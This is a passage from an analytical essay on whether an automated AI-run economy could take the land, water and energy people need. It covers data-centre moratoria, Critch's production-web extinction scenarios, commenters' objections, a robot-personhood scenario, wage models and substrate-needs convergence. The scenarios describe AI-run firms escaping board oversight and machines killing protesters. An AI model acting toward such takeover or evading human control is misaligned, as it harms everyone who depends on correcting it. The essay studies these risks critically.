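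The pauses vary in strength. Oklahoma City's pause runs to the end of 2027 but covers only sites that could use more than 75 megawatts, and the council has exempted two projects (KGOU, *Central Oklahoma cities extend pause on data center development*, 2026). New York has a statewide moratorium, and *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) describes a stricter bill that was on its way to the governor in early December. Oregon's governor asked the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium.

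Virginia has more than 400 data centres and the most heated debate over them. In October Perry, a state legislator whose district includes part of Loudoun County, the centre of the industry, proposed a three-year statewide halt from July 2027. Her bill would stop local governments from approving new sites and the state from approving their power connections and on-site generators, according to Potomac Local's *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026). Republicans have promised their own bill. Governor Abigail Spanberger prefers tighter rules, and *Virginia environmental groups ask for data center pause* (Kutner, 2026) reports that she doesn't support a pause.

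Without waiting for the state, Loudoun County's board voted seven to one, with one abstention, to stop accepting data centre applications for a year, even though the county expects $1.3 billion from data centres in its 2027 budget, about 40% of its revenue. The county has 245 data centres built or under construction. The Russian trade site ServerNews reports the vote in *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* and adds that Amazon had dropped a large project in late October because of the county's opposition.

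When some New Mexico legislators proposed a statewide moratorium on data centers in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December, governor-elect Deb Haaland had promised to order a pause on her first day in office, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Representative Nathan Small, an early supporter of a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI, now backs a moratorium too, and says constituents had raised concerns about electricity prices and water use. Voters changed these politicians' positions within five months, though few of the politicians can have been short of water or unable to pay an electricity bill themselves.

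These disputes show that competition for power, water and clean air can be serious in one place while remaining small nationally, and that public pressure can still stop a local project. But a county's moratorium doesn't reduce the demand for computing, and a company that Loudoun turns away can build in another county or state. People ran the companies, utilities and councils in all these disputes, so the disputes can't show how an AI-run economy would treat a river or a neighbourhood's air.

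## How could a network of automated companies use up what people need to live?

Much of the argument that an AI-run economy would ruin people's environment depends on stories about how such an economy might develop. In Critch's production web story, from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI leads to human extinction without any one person, company or machine being the main cause. He deliberately offers few solutions because, he argues, bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to stop them.

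### From management software to lost farmland

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that can both plan and use ordinary language. Technology companies turn it into software that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, including settling conflicts among staff. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.

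The most automated firms can negotiate faster and handle more deals at once, so they begin to trade mainly with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities do business with a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. One company in the group develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and the group can operate without any input from outside companies.

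At first the public does well, because the firms sell many goods cheaply. But human-run banks are too slow for the firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Even the firms' board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Courts offer little help because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies no longer need to keep people happy, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

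Some of the early steps resemble what companies already do. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) describes a Siemens project at PepsiCo in which AI agents plan changes to production and check them in simulation. The project's self-reported results are 20% more throughput and a 10–15% cut in capital spending. If they are right, PepsiCo's competitors have a good reason to do the same. The paper also predicts that factories run this way will fail in new ways, because agents can make individually sensible choices that work badly together, and people may be unable to follow decisions that pass through several agents. But PepsiCo still makes drinks and snacks for people, and people still own its shares.

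In the story, full automation can happen without anyone intending it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the story with companies automating one department at a time because each change makes them more efficient. Critch and Russell also point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. No single firm was responsible, which supports Critch's point about blame. But people were able to step in and reverse the damage, which they can't do in his story.

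### Four versions with the same ending

Critch tells four versions of the story. In version 1a, software replaces managers first and engineers later. In version 1b, coding assistants replace engineers first, and one of the automated firms then writes software to replace managers. AI has so far taken over much more programming than management, so real events look closer to 1b.

In Version 1c, banks and governments have a better chance. The banks automate and keep up with the companies' transactions, and regulators demand regular reports on how the companies spend money and how their objectives benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Some people ask their governments to shut the network down, but officials see no way to do so without fighting a civil war against the companies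 and everyone who depends on them.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a reason countries might compete like this. Automated companies bring in a lot of revenue without needing schools or hospitals, so a government that offers them tax breaks gets the money at little cost. Critch and Russell similarly think that existing privacy laws in Europe and California may only decide where harmful algorithms operate, unless other places adopt such laws too.

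In Version 1d, which is much faster, automated organisations that broker deals in a new digital currency cover Earth with factories little more than a year after their launch. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more every day until its resources run out. If none ran out, one factory would become more than 60 million in ten days. Critch doesn't derive this rate from engineering data, so it illustrates how fast such a process might go if machines could copy themselves that easily, and is not a forecast.

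Which jobs disappear first and how banks and regulators respond vary between versions of the scenario, but competition always pushes companies to produce more with fewer people. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is agent-agnostic because it makes little difference who carries out each step, and robust because it continues when something disturbs it. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Someone who wants to keep one person away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that person's alone.

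Critch thinks a robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that keeps it on course as a thermostat does for temperature. In the production web, that mechanism is competition. If a firm keeps its human managers and becomes slower, its customers go elsewhere and the network keeps growing. Such processes can also be beneficial. Critch endorses a proposal to have organisations compete to supply good regulation, which he hopes would protect people in the same self-sustaining way.

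Critch's four versions describe different routes to the same outcome, but each requires competition strong enough to punish almost any firm or country that slows down. This makes them weaker evidence than four independent scenarios would be, since all four fail if real competition is weaker than that. One reviewer, who gets everyone they mentor in AI alignment to study the post, was unconvinced that competition is this strong, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against firms that automate too much. The reviewer thought that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these problems.

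### Scott Alexander's ascended economy

Critch credits an earlier version of the idea to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which Alexander describes as inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, he imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother drives her child to football in a car that uses its batteries. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, raising profits each time. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and the company no longer does anything for people.

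Such an economy could keep growing with no human customers. In Alexander's simplest example, one company buys steel and makes mining robots, and another buys the robots and produces steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they could keep expanding even if no one else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander doubts that this would happen except by accident. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on. Every chain of production should therefore lead back to something a person wants. Ownership should lead back to people too, because even if companies own other companies, the first investors were human. But he warns that if a hundred layers of companies each slightly misinterpret what their customers in the layer below want, the last layer could be doing something that no person wants.

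He also thinks a company could follow its instructions and still kill its owners. If its goal is to maximise shareholder value, the shareholders don't need to be alive. He doesn't expect the future to look like this, mainly because he thinks a superintelligent AI would emerge and transform everything before anyone could build an economy around it.

### Why would a company let its own shareholders starve?

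Critch's post said that each company's goal could loosely be described as "maximizing production" in its industry. In the comments, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, asked why any company would have that goal if the AI running it was trying to do what its shareholders wanted. Competition might force every company to invest heavily, but it doesn't determine what the owners eventually do with the proceeds.

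He found the ending especially hard to explain. The machines in the story still build factories and supply electricity. If they were working for human owners, he would expect them to put the same effort into securing food and oxygen when these became scarce. He also asked why an automated chief executive aligned with its board wouldn't tell the board what was coming.

Critch answered that the boards would already have given up their chance to hear it. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the members want. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them, even though it may warn that its decisions will match the members' wishes less closely. Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree on a halt, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one reason.

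Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He noted that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 becomes almost zero. Slight errors could add up to a large departure from what people want, as Alexander's hundred layers of companies could. However, the arithmetic assumes that every error compounds the last and that nobody corrects any of them. In Critch's story, errors go uncorrected only because the boards stop checking.

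Christiano accepted that alignment has degrees but said that Critch was describing a badly misaligned system. To him, an AI that satisfies its board on each decision while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had similarly objected that the story's disasters happened because the AI systems weren't aligned with their own users, which is a familiar problem even with a single AI. She accepted that AI systems aligned with different people might still interact in a way that was bad for everyone, but thought those people could ask their AI to help design systems that cooperate better.

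Part of this disagreement is about what to call the failure. Critch and Christiano both think an automated company whose board never checks on it could end up harming the board. They differ on whether competition would push well-aligned companies into that position. Christiano thinks keeping people alive and well would take so few resources that a company doing it would fall behind only extremely slowly. Critch agreed that it would take few resources in the long run, but he expected companies that care only about growth to gain a decisive lead early on.

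To explain that lead, Critch suggested that the production-focused parts of different companies and countries would cooperate unusually well because they share a simple goal. Christiano asked for a concrete example. He imagined manufacturers of the same product in the US and China and said that an American firm that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold it. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other lower prices if both gained. They might, but this would be an ordinary business deal, and it doesn't explain why either company would stop paying its shareholders. Christiano's argument seems stronger on this point.

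Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that governments would be so passive. The most powerful countries have regulated companies and invaded smaller countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that an uncontrolled machine economy would kill them too, and a handful of countries could then force everyone to slow down. Critch saw at least a 10% chance that competing societies would each loosen control over their technology this century until humanity died out. Shulman thought the US and China might knowingly take enormous risks but probably wouldn't.

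Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, concluded that the production web story needs both poor alignment and poor coordination, and that fixing either one would make it much less plausible. Critch agreed. This makes the story a narrower warning than it first seems, but the two failures could easily happen together, because companies in a hurry to compete are likely to deploy systems they have not aligned well.

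### A scenario in which robots own themselves

A later scenario gives a different answer to Christiano's question about owners. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe five ways that AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all people. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto. Only one of the five scenarios involves no intention to kill, and its early steps have dates:

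- By 2026, companies in many industries routinely use language models for business correspondence, and customers who reach a human ask for a machine instead.
- From 2027, humanoid robots become common as assistants, until they make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities.
- By 2028 or 2029, there are widespread debates about whether robots are conscious, and some places eventually give certain robots the same legal rights as people. AI systems advise politicians and later hold office themselves.
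- In 2030, robots enter the workforce as legal persons. They promise to give their earnings to charity, apart from small dividends for their creators and supporters.

Robots then become the main producers, customers and voters, and only the tiny fraction of people who own robots still matter economically. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines also builds up in some places. People protest, but they are outnumbered, and the machines kill those who turn to violence. Most of the rest die of hunger or other side effects within a few years after the world gives up agriculture.

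The 2026 step has partly come true. Many companies use language models for correspondence, though there is little sign of customers demanding to speak to a machine. The 2027 step looks too early. New York would need about 170,000 humanoid robots for them to make up 2% of the human-shaped figures in the city. Industry estimates put worldwide shipments in 2025 at somewhat more than 10,000, so even several times that number in 2026 would not be enough for New York alone.

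The scenario's later steps aren't due yet, and the early evidence is mixed. In 2025 Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister, with responsibility for public procurement, but Idaho and Utah had already passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. An error of several years in the dates wouldn't refute the scenario, which depends more on the order of events than on their timing.

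The robots' legal rights are essential to the scenario because they remove the human shareholders, but they are also the hardest step to believe. People would have to vote, or let their representatives vote, to allow robots to outnumber them at the polls. New Mexico's voters quickly turned politicians against data centres, and they would presumably object even more strongly to losing their farms.

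The robots' behaviour is difficult to explain too. They have promised their earnings to charity, and many people think of them as friends, yet they do nothing when people begin to starve. Critch and Tsimerman say only that the moral case for preserving humanity has little political force by then. Perhaps the robots' promises were never sincere, or their idea of charity doesn't include people, but either would be a failure of alignment, as Kosoy and Christiano argued about the earlier story.

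### Changing the companies or easing the competition

In his 2021 post, Critch recommends two kinds of remedy and thinks both are probably necessary. One is to give every AI system and company a strong preference against people losing their place in the world or dying out. The other is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and find ways for companies and countries to cooperate more. He admits that nobody yet knows what level would be tolerable in any given industry.

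Critch and Russell want regulators to classify and test algorithms much as the US Food and Drug Administration tests food and medicines. They also suggest requiring companies to report how much computing they use, just as companies report on money and controlled substances. A single company might not notice a dangerous pattern of trade, so Critch and Russell want an institution with a worldwide view to regularly assess whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated part of the economy.

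Such an institution would address the point in the story when people understand the danger but can no longer act. Critch and Russell compare this kind of dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, and so have to protect the trees. If an inspector found that a country could not feed itself without its automated companies, the government could pay to keep some farms and power stations under human control before it needed them. This would be expensive, and a country that did it alone would have higher costs than its rivals.

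By 2024 Critch had become more pessimistic, and his explanation had changed. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he put a 44% probability on this kind of extinction process happening between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. He expected it to involve pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. His estimate is a personal judgement, and it is much higher than the 10% or more he had earlier given for a similar outcome over the whole century.

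In his 2021 story, the boards all wanted to slow down but failed to agree. He later also expected a growing and increasingly powerful group of people to be content for machines to replace humanity. If he is right, better bargaining would not be enough, because some of the people bargaining would not want to stop. Their views would also explain how automated companies could harm humanity while doing what their owners wanted, but this explanation depends on an assumption about what powerful people will want rather than on a failure of alignment.

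Critch's remedy was to strengthen industries that exist to care for people, such as healthcare. If those industries gained enough from AI, they would have the money and the commercial motive to defend policies that keep people alive. He called this regulatory capture by humanity, adapting the usual term for an industry gaining control of its own regulators. One commenter on the post didn't understand how this would work in practice, and thought that technology advanced enough to run an economy without people could probably kill everyone, by accident or on purpose, before a slow loss of resources did.

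### Which steps does Critch argue for?

Critch gives good reasons for the early part of his story. Companies copy rivals who cut costs, firms that can complete a deal in seconds have an obvious reason to prefer partners who can do the same, and governments compete for investment. His claim that regulators would fall behind is also believable, since DuPont kept regulators poorly informed about its pollution for decades without using AI.

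The claim that humans would lose ownership has much less support. Critch explains why boards might stop supervising their companies, but he doesn't show that they would be unable to resume supervision when something went wrong. He also assumes that the software would learn to pursue production for its own sake. In their 2023 version, Critch and Russell instead have the software learn to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status by imitating human business leaders. That goal is more realistic, but software that imitated business leaders closely might also pick up some of their attachments, such as chief executives' preference for keeping their home states clean.

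All four versions describe the loss of farmland, water and oxygen in the same single sentence. Critch does not estimate how large the companies would have to become, or say what they would use the land for or why they would not take water from the sea. Oxygen is his least convincing example, because industry would have to consume an enormous amount before people noticed. Critch and Tsimerman's example of solar panels is better because it gives the machines a use for the land. But a farm would disappear only if electricity from its fields were worth more than the food, and neither scenario includes any prices.

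## Could machines outbid people for land, energy and food?

Markets often move land, water and power from one use to another, and this can displace people without anyone intending harm. When an office firm will pay more for a city-centre flat than the family renting it, the family moves out. Some researchers think machines could displace people in the same way. They argue that this could happen if machines earn more from a field or a megawatt than people can pay for it, even if robots have no votes and company boards keep checking on their software, unlike in Critch's story.

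### How people could go short in a rich economy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that markets serve people because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. In the US, pay for work has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems did most of the work, most of that pay would go to whoever owned them, and producers would shift toward making what those owners wanted to buy.

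People might still live well. With investments or government payments, they could own more than they do now while having less and less say in what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The worse case is absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

Rising prices could push people out of these markets step by step. If a company can earn more from an extra megawatt than households would pay for it, it offers a higher price, and electricity then costs more for everyone, including fertiliser makers and the owners of cold stores. As prices rise, households buy less, and suppliers such as flour mills close when they can no longer cover their costs. Some goods then become unavailable even to people who could have paid a little more. Kulveit and colleagues expect the change to be gradual and uneven,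 beginning with goods that use a lot of resources. Entertainment and other things that take mostly thinking to produce could become very cheap even while some people cannot afford enough food.

Richer people have already outbid poorer ones in this way. Noah Smith gives two examples in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his economics blog, Noahpinion. Agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In late nineteenth-century India, farmers grew cash crops for distant buyers, which probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

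### A hectare of wheat and a hectare of solar panels

A hectare of average wheat land produces about 3.5 tonnes of grain a year. Once milled, that can supply all the calories of about 13 people, at 2,100 kilocalories a day each. At $230 a tonne, the farmer sells the grain for about $800.

If the owner covered the same hectare with solar panels, the panels would produce about 0.7 gigawatt-hours a year, or 80 kilowatts on average. This assumes six acres per megawatt of capacity and an average output of a fifth of capacity. The electricity would run about 80 AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, at one kilowatt each, not counting cooling. At a wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour, the year's electricity would sell for about $35,000, more than 40 times as much as the wheat.

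The accelerators' owner could pay far more than that. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the 80 chips bring in about $1.4 million a year, and electricity costs only 2.5% of that. Most of the rest goes on the chips and the building. Even so, doubling the price of power would hardly affect the business, but it could ruin a fertiliser plant or leave a poor household without heating.

### Why farmers still grow wheat

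Most of the $35,000 pays for the panels. If they cost $1 a watt to install, a hectare costs about $410,000, and repaying that over 25 years at 6% interest takes about $32,000 a year. About $3,000 is left for upkeep, insurance and rent. The rent can still be more than a farmer could offer for the land, and some landowners have accepted such offers, but it is far less than 40 times as much.

Demand for solar electricity is limited too. Solar farms all produce most at midday, so each new one lowers the price the others get, and chips that run all night need batteries or another source of power. Enough panels to power every data centre in 2030 would take up only a tiny share of the world's cropland. Many fields are also far from any power line with spare capacity, and many local governments restrict building on good soil.

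Food prices would also rise if farmland became scarce. People cut back on almost everything else before food, so a small shortage raises its price a lot. As solar panels replaced wheat, the remaining wheat fields would earn more, until farming paid as well as solar power. To give farmers an extra $3,000 a hectare, wheat would have to sell for nearly $1,100 a tonne, almost five times the price assumed here. The grain to feed one person for a year would then cost about $300, up from about $60. Most people in rich countries could pay that, and their spending would keep land in farming, but some of the world's poorest people could not.

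This balance depends heavily on the price of electricity. If demand from AI companies doubled the price to $100 per megawatt-hour, the solar hectare would earn $38,000 after the cost of its panels, and wheat would need to reach about $11,000 a tonne to compete. One person's grain would then cost about $3,000 a year, and billions of people live on less than that.

A price that high would probably not last while other land was available. Investors would build solar farms in deserts, on dry pasture and on roofs, where space is cheap, and the extra supply would bring the price down. Panels would replace wheat on a large scale only after developers had run out of cheap sites, or of power lines to reach them. Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, in which solar panels replace farms in region after region, therefore implies a machine economy vastly larger than today's.

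### Could people still earn enough to compete?

Whether most people can pay $300 or $3,000 for grain depends on their wages. Smith (2024) argues that people might keep plentiful, well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that producers should specialise in the work for which they give up the least.

In his example, a certain amount of computing power can do either an hour of a doctor's work worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor's hour is worth $200. If the computing power is used for engineering and the human sees the patients, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patients, it produces $1,000 instead of the $2,000 it could have produced in engineering. The human keeps the job, despite producing a fifth as much value per hour, because the computing power is worth more in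 engineering.

The example works only if computing power is scarce for reasons that don't affect people. Suppose the owner could get more of it by buying more energy, and the energy needed to feed and house the doctor could instead produce another $2,000 of engineering. The owner could then outbid the doctor for the energy. Smith compares this with what happened to horses, whose comparative advantage was in pulling things. Horses could still pull as well after cars arrived, but the city land and human care they needed became more valuable in other uses, and their numbers collapsed.

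Smith thinks computing power may stay scarce because chip factories are extremely expensive and their cost has been doubling about every four years. The 2026 version of his essay puts more weight on the danger that AI will take too much of the energy and land that people need, and he now presents the essay as an argument for some kind of legal limit on data centres to prevent this. On this view, good wages depend on governments as well as on comparative advantage.

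Computing power is still scarce, but supply is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports an estimate that memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million AI agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open ones. The world has more than three billion workers. Smith replies to critics who expect computing to become very cheap that a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it, so it would still be worth saving for its best uses. This may be right, but it doesn't establish how much bread an hour of human work would buy.

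Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes that objection with a standard formula for an economy's output, *Y = A L^a K^b W^c*. Output (*Y*) depends on technology (*A*), labour (*L*), capital such as machines and buildings (*K*), and land or another resource that investment can't expand (*W*). The exponents add up to 1. Barnett assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any human job, vastly increases the supply of labour. If labour and capital grow together while land and technology stay the same, each worker has less land to work with, and the wage falls.

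The size of *c* determines how fast wages fall. If it is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital cuts wages by half, and a millionfold increase cuts them by about three-quarters. These falls are small for such large expansions, but they would be steeper if industry couldn't substitute machines for land as easily as this formula assumes. New technology raises wages, and Barnett expects this to outweigh the fall for many years. He thinks wages will eventually fall because progress must slow down. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

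Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth often pushed wages down towards subsistence but could not hold them below it for long, because hungry workers died or had fewer children, and labour became scarcer. AGI would remove this floor, because machines could keep working for a wage that covered only their electricity and repairs, even if no person could live on it. Comparative advantage would still give everyone some job to do, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law makes jobs pay above any particular level. Barnett's personal guess is that human wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

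In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages. Restrepo, who discloses that he sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, also assumes that AI can do all work if it has enough computing power. In his model, a worker's pay settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Total wages level off higher than they were before AGI, but output keeps growing with computing power, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

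In his proof, Restrepo imagines sending a small fraction of workers to a zone without AI, where they produce exactly as before and earn their old wages. If the AI economy paid workers less than that in total, moving some of them into the zone would raise output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. But workers in the zone also need fields and power stations. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if such resources are scarce, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AI economy.

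Restrepo and Barnett both assume that machines can do any work, so they disagree mostly about how scarce land and energy will be. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends his model and finds another possible protection for workers' income. If robots stay much more expensive than software, people go on doing some physical work, and labour keeps a positive share of income however much computing power grows. The paper leaves estimating that cost difference to later research.

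Wages show little sign of collapsing yet. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the fall in labour's share of income accounted for 16% of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019, so pay can rise while labour's share shrinks. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the economy is 32% larger by 2030, pay for cognitive work is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and pay for other work rises. That loss would hurt many people but would not bring them close to starvation. The pessimistic results come from models in which machines do nearly everything. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), labour's share falls towards zero in every standard model of automation once automation has gone far enough.

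### Who owns the land

Falling wages don't have to leave anyone hungry. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who run a company that aims to automate work, predict that most people will be much better off as wages collapse, because they also have income from investments. Restrepo similarly argues that even if land were scarce and AI did not expand its supply, the total income from wages and land would still rise, and people own the land.

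People as a group would gain from higher land prices, but some own a great deal of land and others own none. If everyone owned an equal share of the world's cropland, about a fifth of a hectare, each person could rent half to a solar developer and still grow enough wheat on the rest to survive. Everyone would then become richer as machines offered more for land. But a city tenant with no land, savings or pension gains nothing when land prices rise, and pays more for food.

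Landowners also have to eat, so their spending would keep some farms going, but perhaps not many. A million owners could feed themselves on wheat from about 77,000 hectares, around 0.005% of the world's cropland, and rent out everything else. Their bodily needs would lead them to keep their own surroundings habitable, but not everyone's, much as air purifiers cleaned the leaders' compound in Beijing while the city stayed smoggy.

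People also have to keep what they own. Barnett warns that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered in 2018 whether competition from AI might leave people too weak to defend their property rights. They also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example fits relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, since the aristocrats lost their influence but did not go hungry. Owning farmland is a better position than owning shares in a declining company, because farmland is scarce and people need it to live.

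Smith and Kulveit's team both also raise the possibility that some AI systems might come to own themselves or their equipment. Restrepo's reassurance would then fail, because it depends on the income from machines and land always going to people.

Governments could also share out the gains, for instance by taxing AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this would change who depends on whom, though they do not claim it would fail to feed people. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to be healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. If it were funded by AI revenue and paid its citizens an allowance, they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. They compare this with states funded by oil, which have less need to listen to their people. Oil states differ a great deal, though. Norway has remained a democracy, and several Gulf monarchies pay their citizens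 generously, perhaps partly because their rulers still need loyal soldiers and officials.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios like this one leave out what people would do about it. He says that in Kulveit's account, feedback only makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people who lose jobs or independence to organise against AI, much as English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12 and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy leading to different results. Fear of advanced AI could change its course before it arrives, a break he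 calls a social singularity.

Jedlička's charge that the feedback runs only one way is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss how voting, strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolt restrain the powerful today. They argue that AI would weaken these restraints, for example by giving governments automated police and armies that can detect unrest early and don't refuse orders. But they do not show that the restraints would weaken before people used them, so he is right that the outcome is less certain than their account suggests.

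Jedlička says little about prices, but they strengthen his case. People are more likely to notice rising food prices than their own loss of influence over culture or company strategy. When food prices jumped in 2007–08, protests broke out in dozens of countries, and governments responded with subsidies and export bans. New Mexico's politicians turned against data centres within months, partly because voters worried about electricity prices. Absolute disempowerment would have to come through much larger price rises.

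However, Barnett's model suggests that land becomes the main constraint late, after machines have multiplied and progress has slowed. Food could therefore stay cheap until governments had automated their security forces and drew most of their revenue from AI, when people would have little left to threaten or withhold. Job losses would come earlier, which makes them a better warning, but protests over jobs do not always succeed. Soldiers put down the machine-breakers of 1811–12, the government hanged or transported some of them, and power looms remained in use. Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived, that some paths could end in disempowerment, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt interrupted them.

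Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries which give up some of AI's benefits to protect their people will fall behind those that don't. This is a serious problem for rules on companies, because companies can move abroad, but less so for rules that protect farmland. A country that reserves enough land, water and power to grow its own food can keep feeding its people even if its neighbours grow much richer, as long as they do not invade it.

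Countries that import much of their food, such as Egypt and Japan, could not protect themselves in this way, because other governments regulate the farmland that supplies it. In 2008, India and Vietnam restricted rice exports to keep prices down at home, which made rice more expensive for the countries that bought it from them.

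## Would self-maintaining machines inevitably make Earth unlivable?

A law that reserves farmland for food works only while someone enforces it. In an AI-run economy, AI systems would probably do much of the enforcing, so people would depend on those systems keeping the goals their designers gave them. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, argues that those goals can't last. He thinks machines that maintain themselves will eventually reshape Earth to suit their hardware and kill all organic life, however safe they were at first. He and Remmelt Ellen, who describes Landry as his mentor, call this substrate-needs convergence. The substrate is the physical material the machines are made of, and Landry and Ellen expect the machines' behaviour to converge on whatever that material needs.

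The British scientist James Lovelock drew almost the opposite conclusion from a similar picture. In *Novacene* (2019), he imagined machines that evolve by natural selection and outgrow human control. But he thought a hot planet would be as bad for them as for people, so they would look after the living things that keep Earth cool.

### From worn-out parts to a dead planet

In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen starts from the fact that physical parts wear out. Machines that keep going without people have to make their own replacements, which means running mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly lines. Ellen thinks of such a system as a changing population of parts and software rather than a single mind with a plan.

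The population varies because the system keeps learning and rebuilding itself. Will Petillo, who summarises the argument without endorsing it in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, lists several sources of variation: a cosmic ray can flip a bit, software can learn something new from its inputs, and a factory can change a design or connect old parts in a new way. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that keep them running or get more of them built, and these become more common. For example, a program that slightly overestimates how many spare pumps a mine needs would end up with more pumps, more warehouses and more copies of itself than an accurate one, even if neither the program nor anyone else intended this.

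The system could look for harmful variants and remove them, but Ellen replies that it can correct only the effects it can detect, model and reach, while selection acts on every physical effect. Correction also leaves behind the variants it misses, much as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria.

The final step in the argument is that hardware and people need different surroundings. Chipmakers melt silicon at more than 1,400 °C, and chips compute best in the cold, while people need to stay near room temperature all their lives. Ellen thinks the two sets of needs barely overlap, so selection for what suits hardware would make Earth deadly to people.

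*Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of essays on the theory, describes a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life as "impossible in principle". If that is right, the only safe choice is not to build one. Alignment researchers already worry about how to give an AI the right goals and how to stop reckless developers from replacing safe systems with unsafe ones. Petillo explains that, under the theory, a safe system must also stay safe as it grows, and the chance of that is zero.

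Landry estimates that selection among machines would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. Natural selection is usually much slower, but Ellen points out that machines would start with ready-made software and factories, copy code exactly, and build new hardware in days or months. These are good reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals, though Ellen doesn't use them to calculate the 500-year figure.

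### Would hardware need a planet that kills people?

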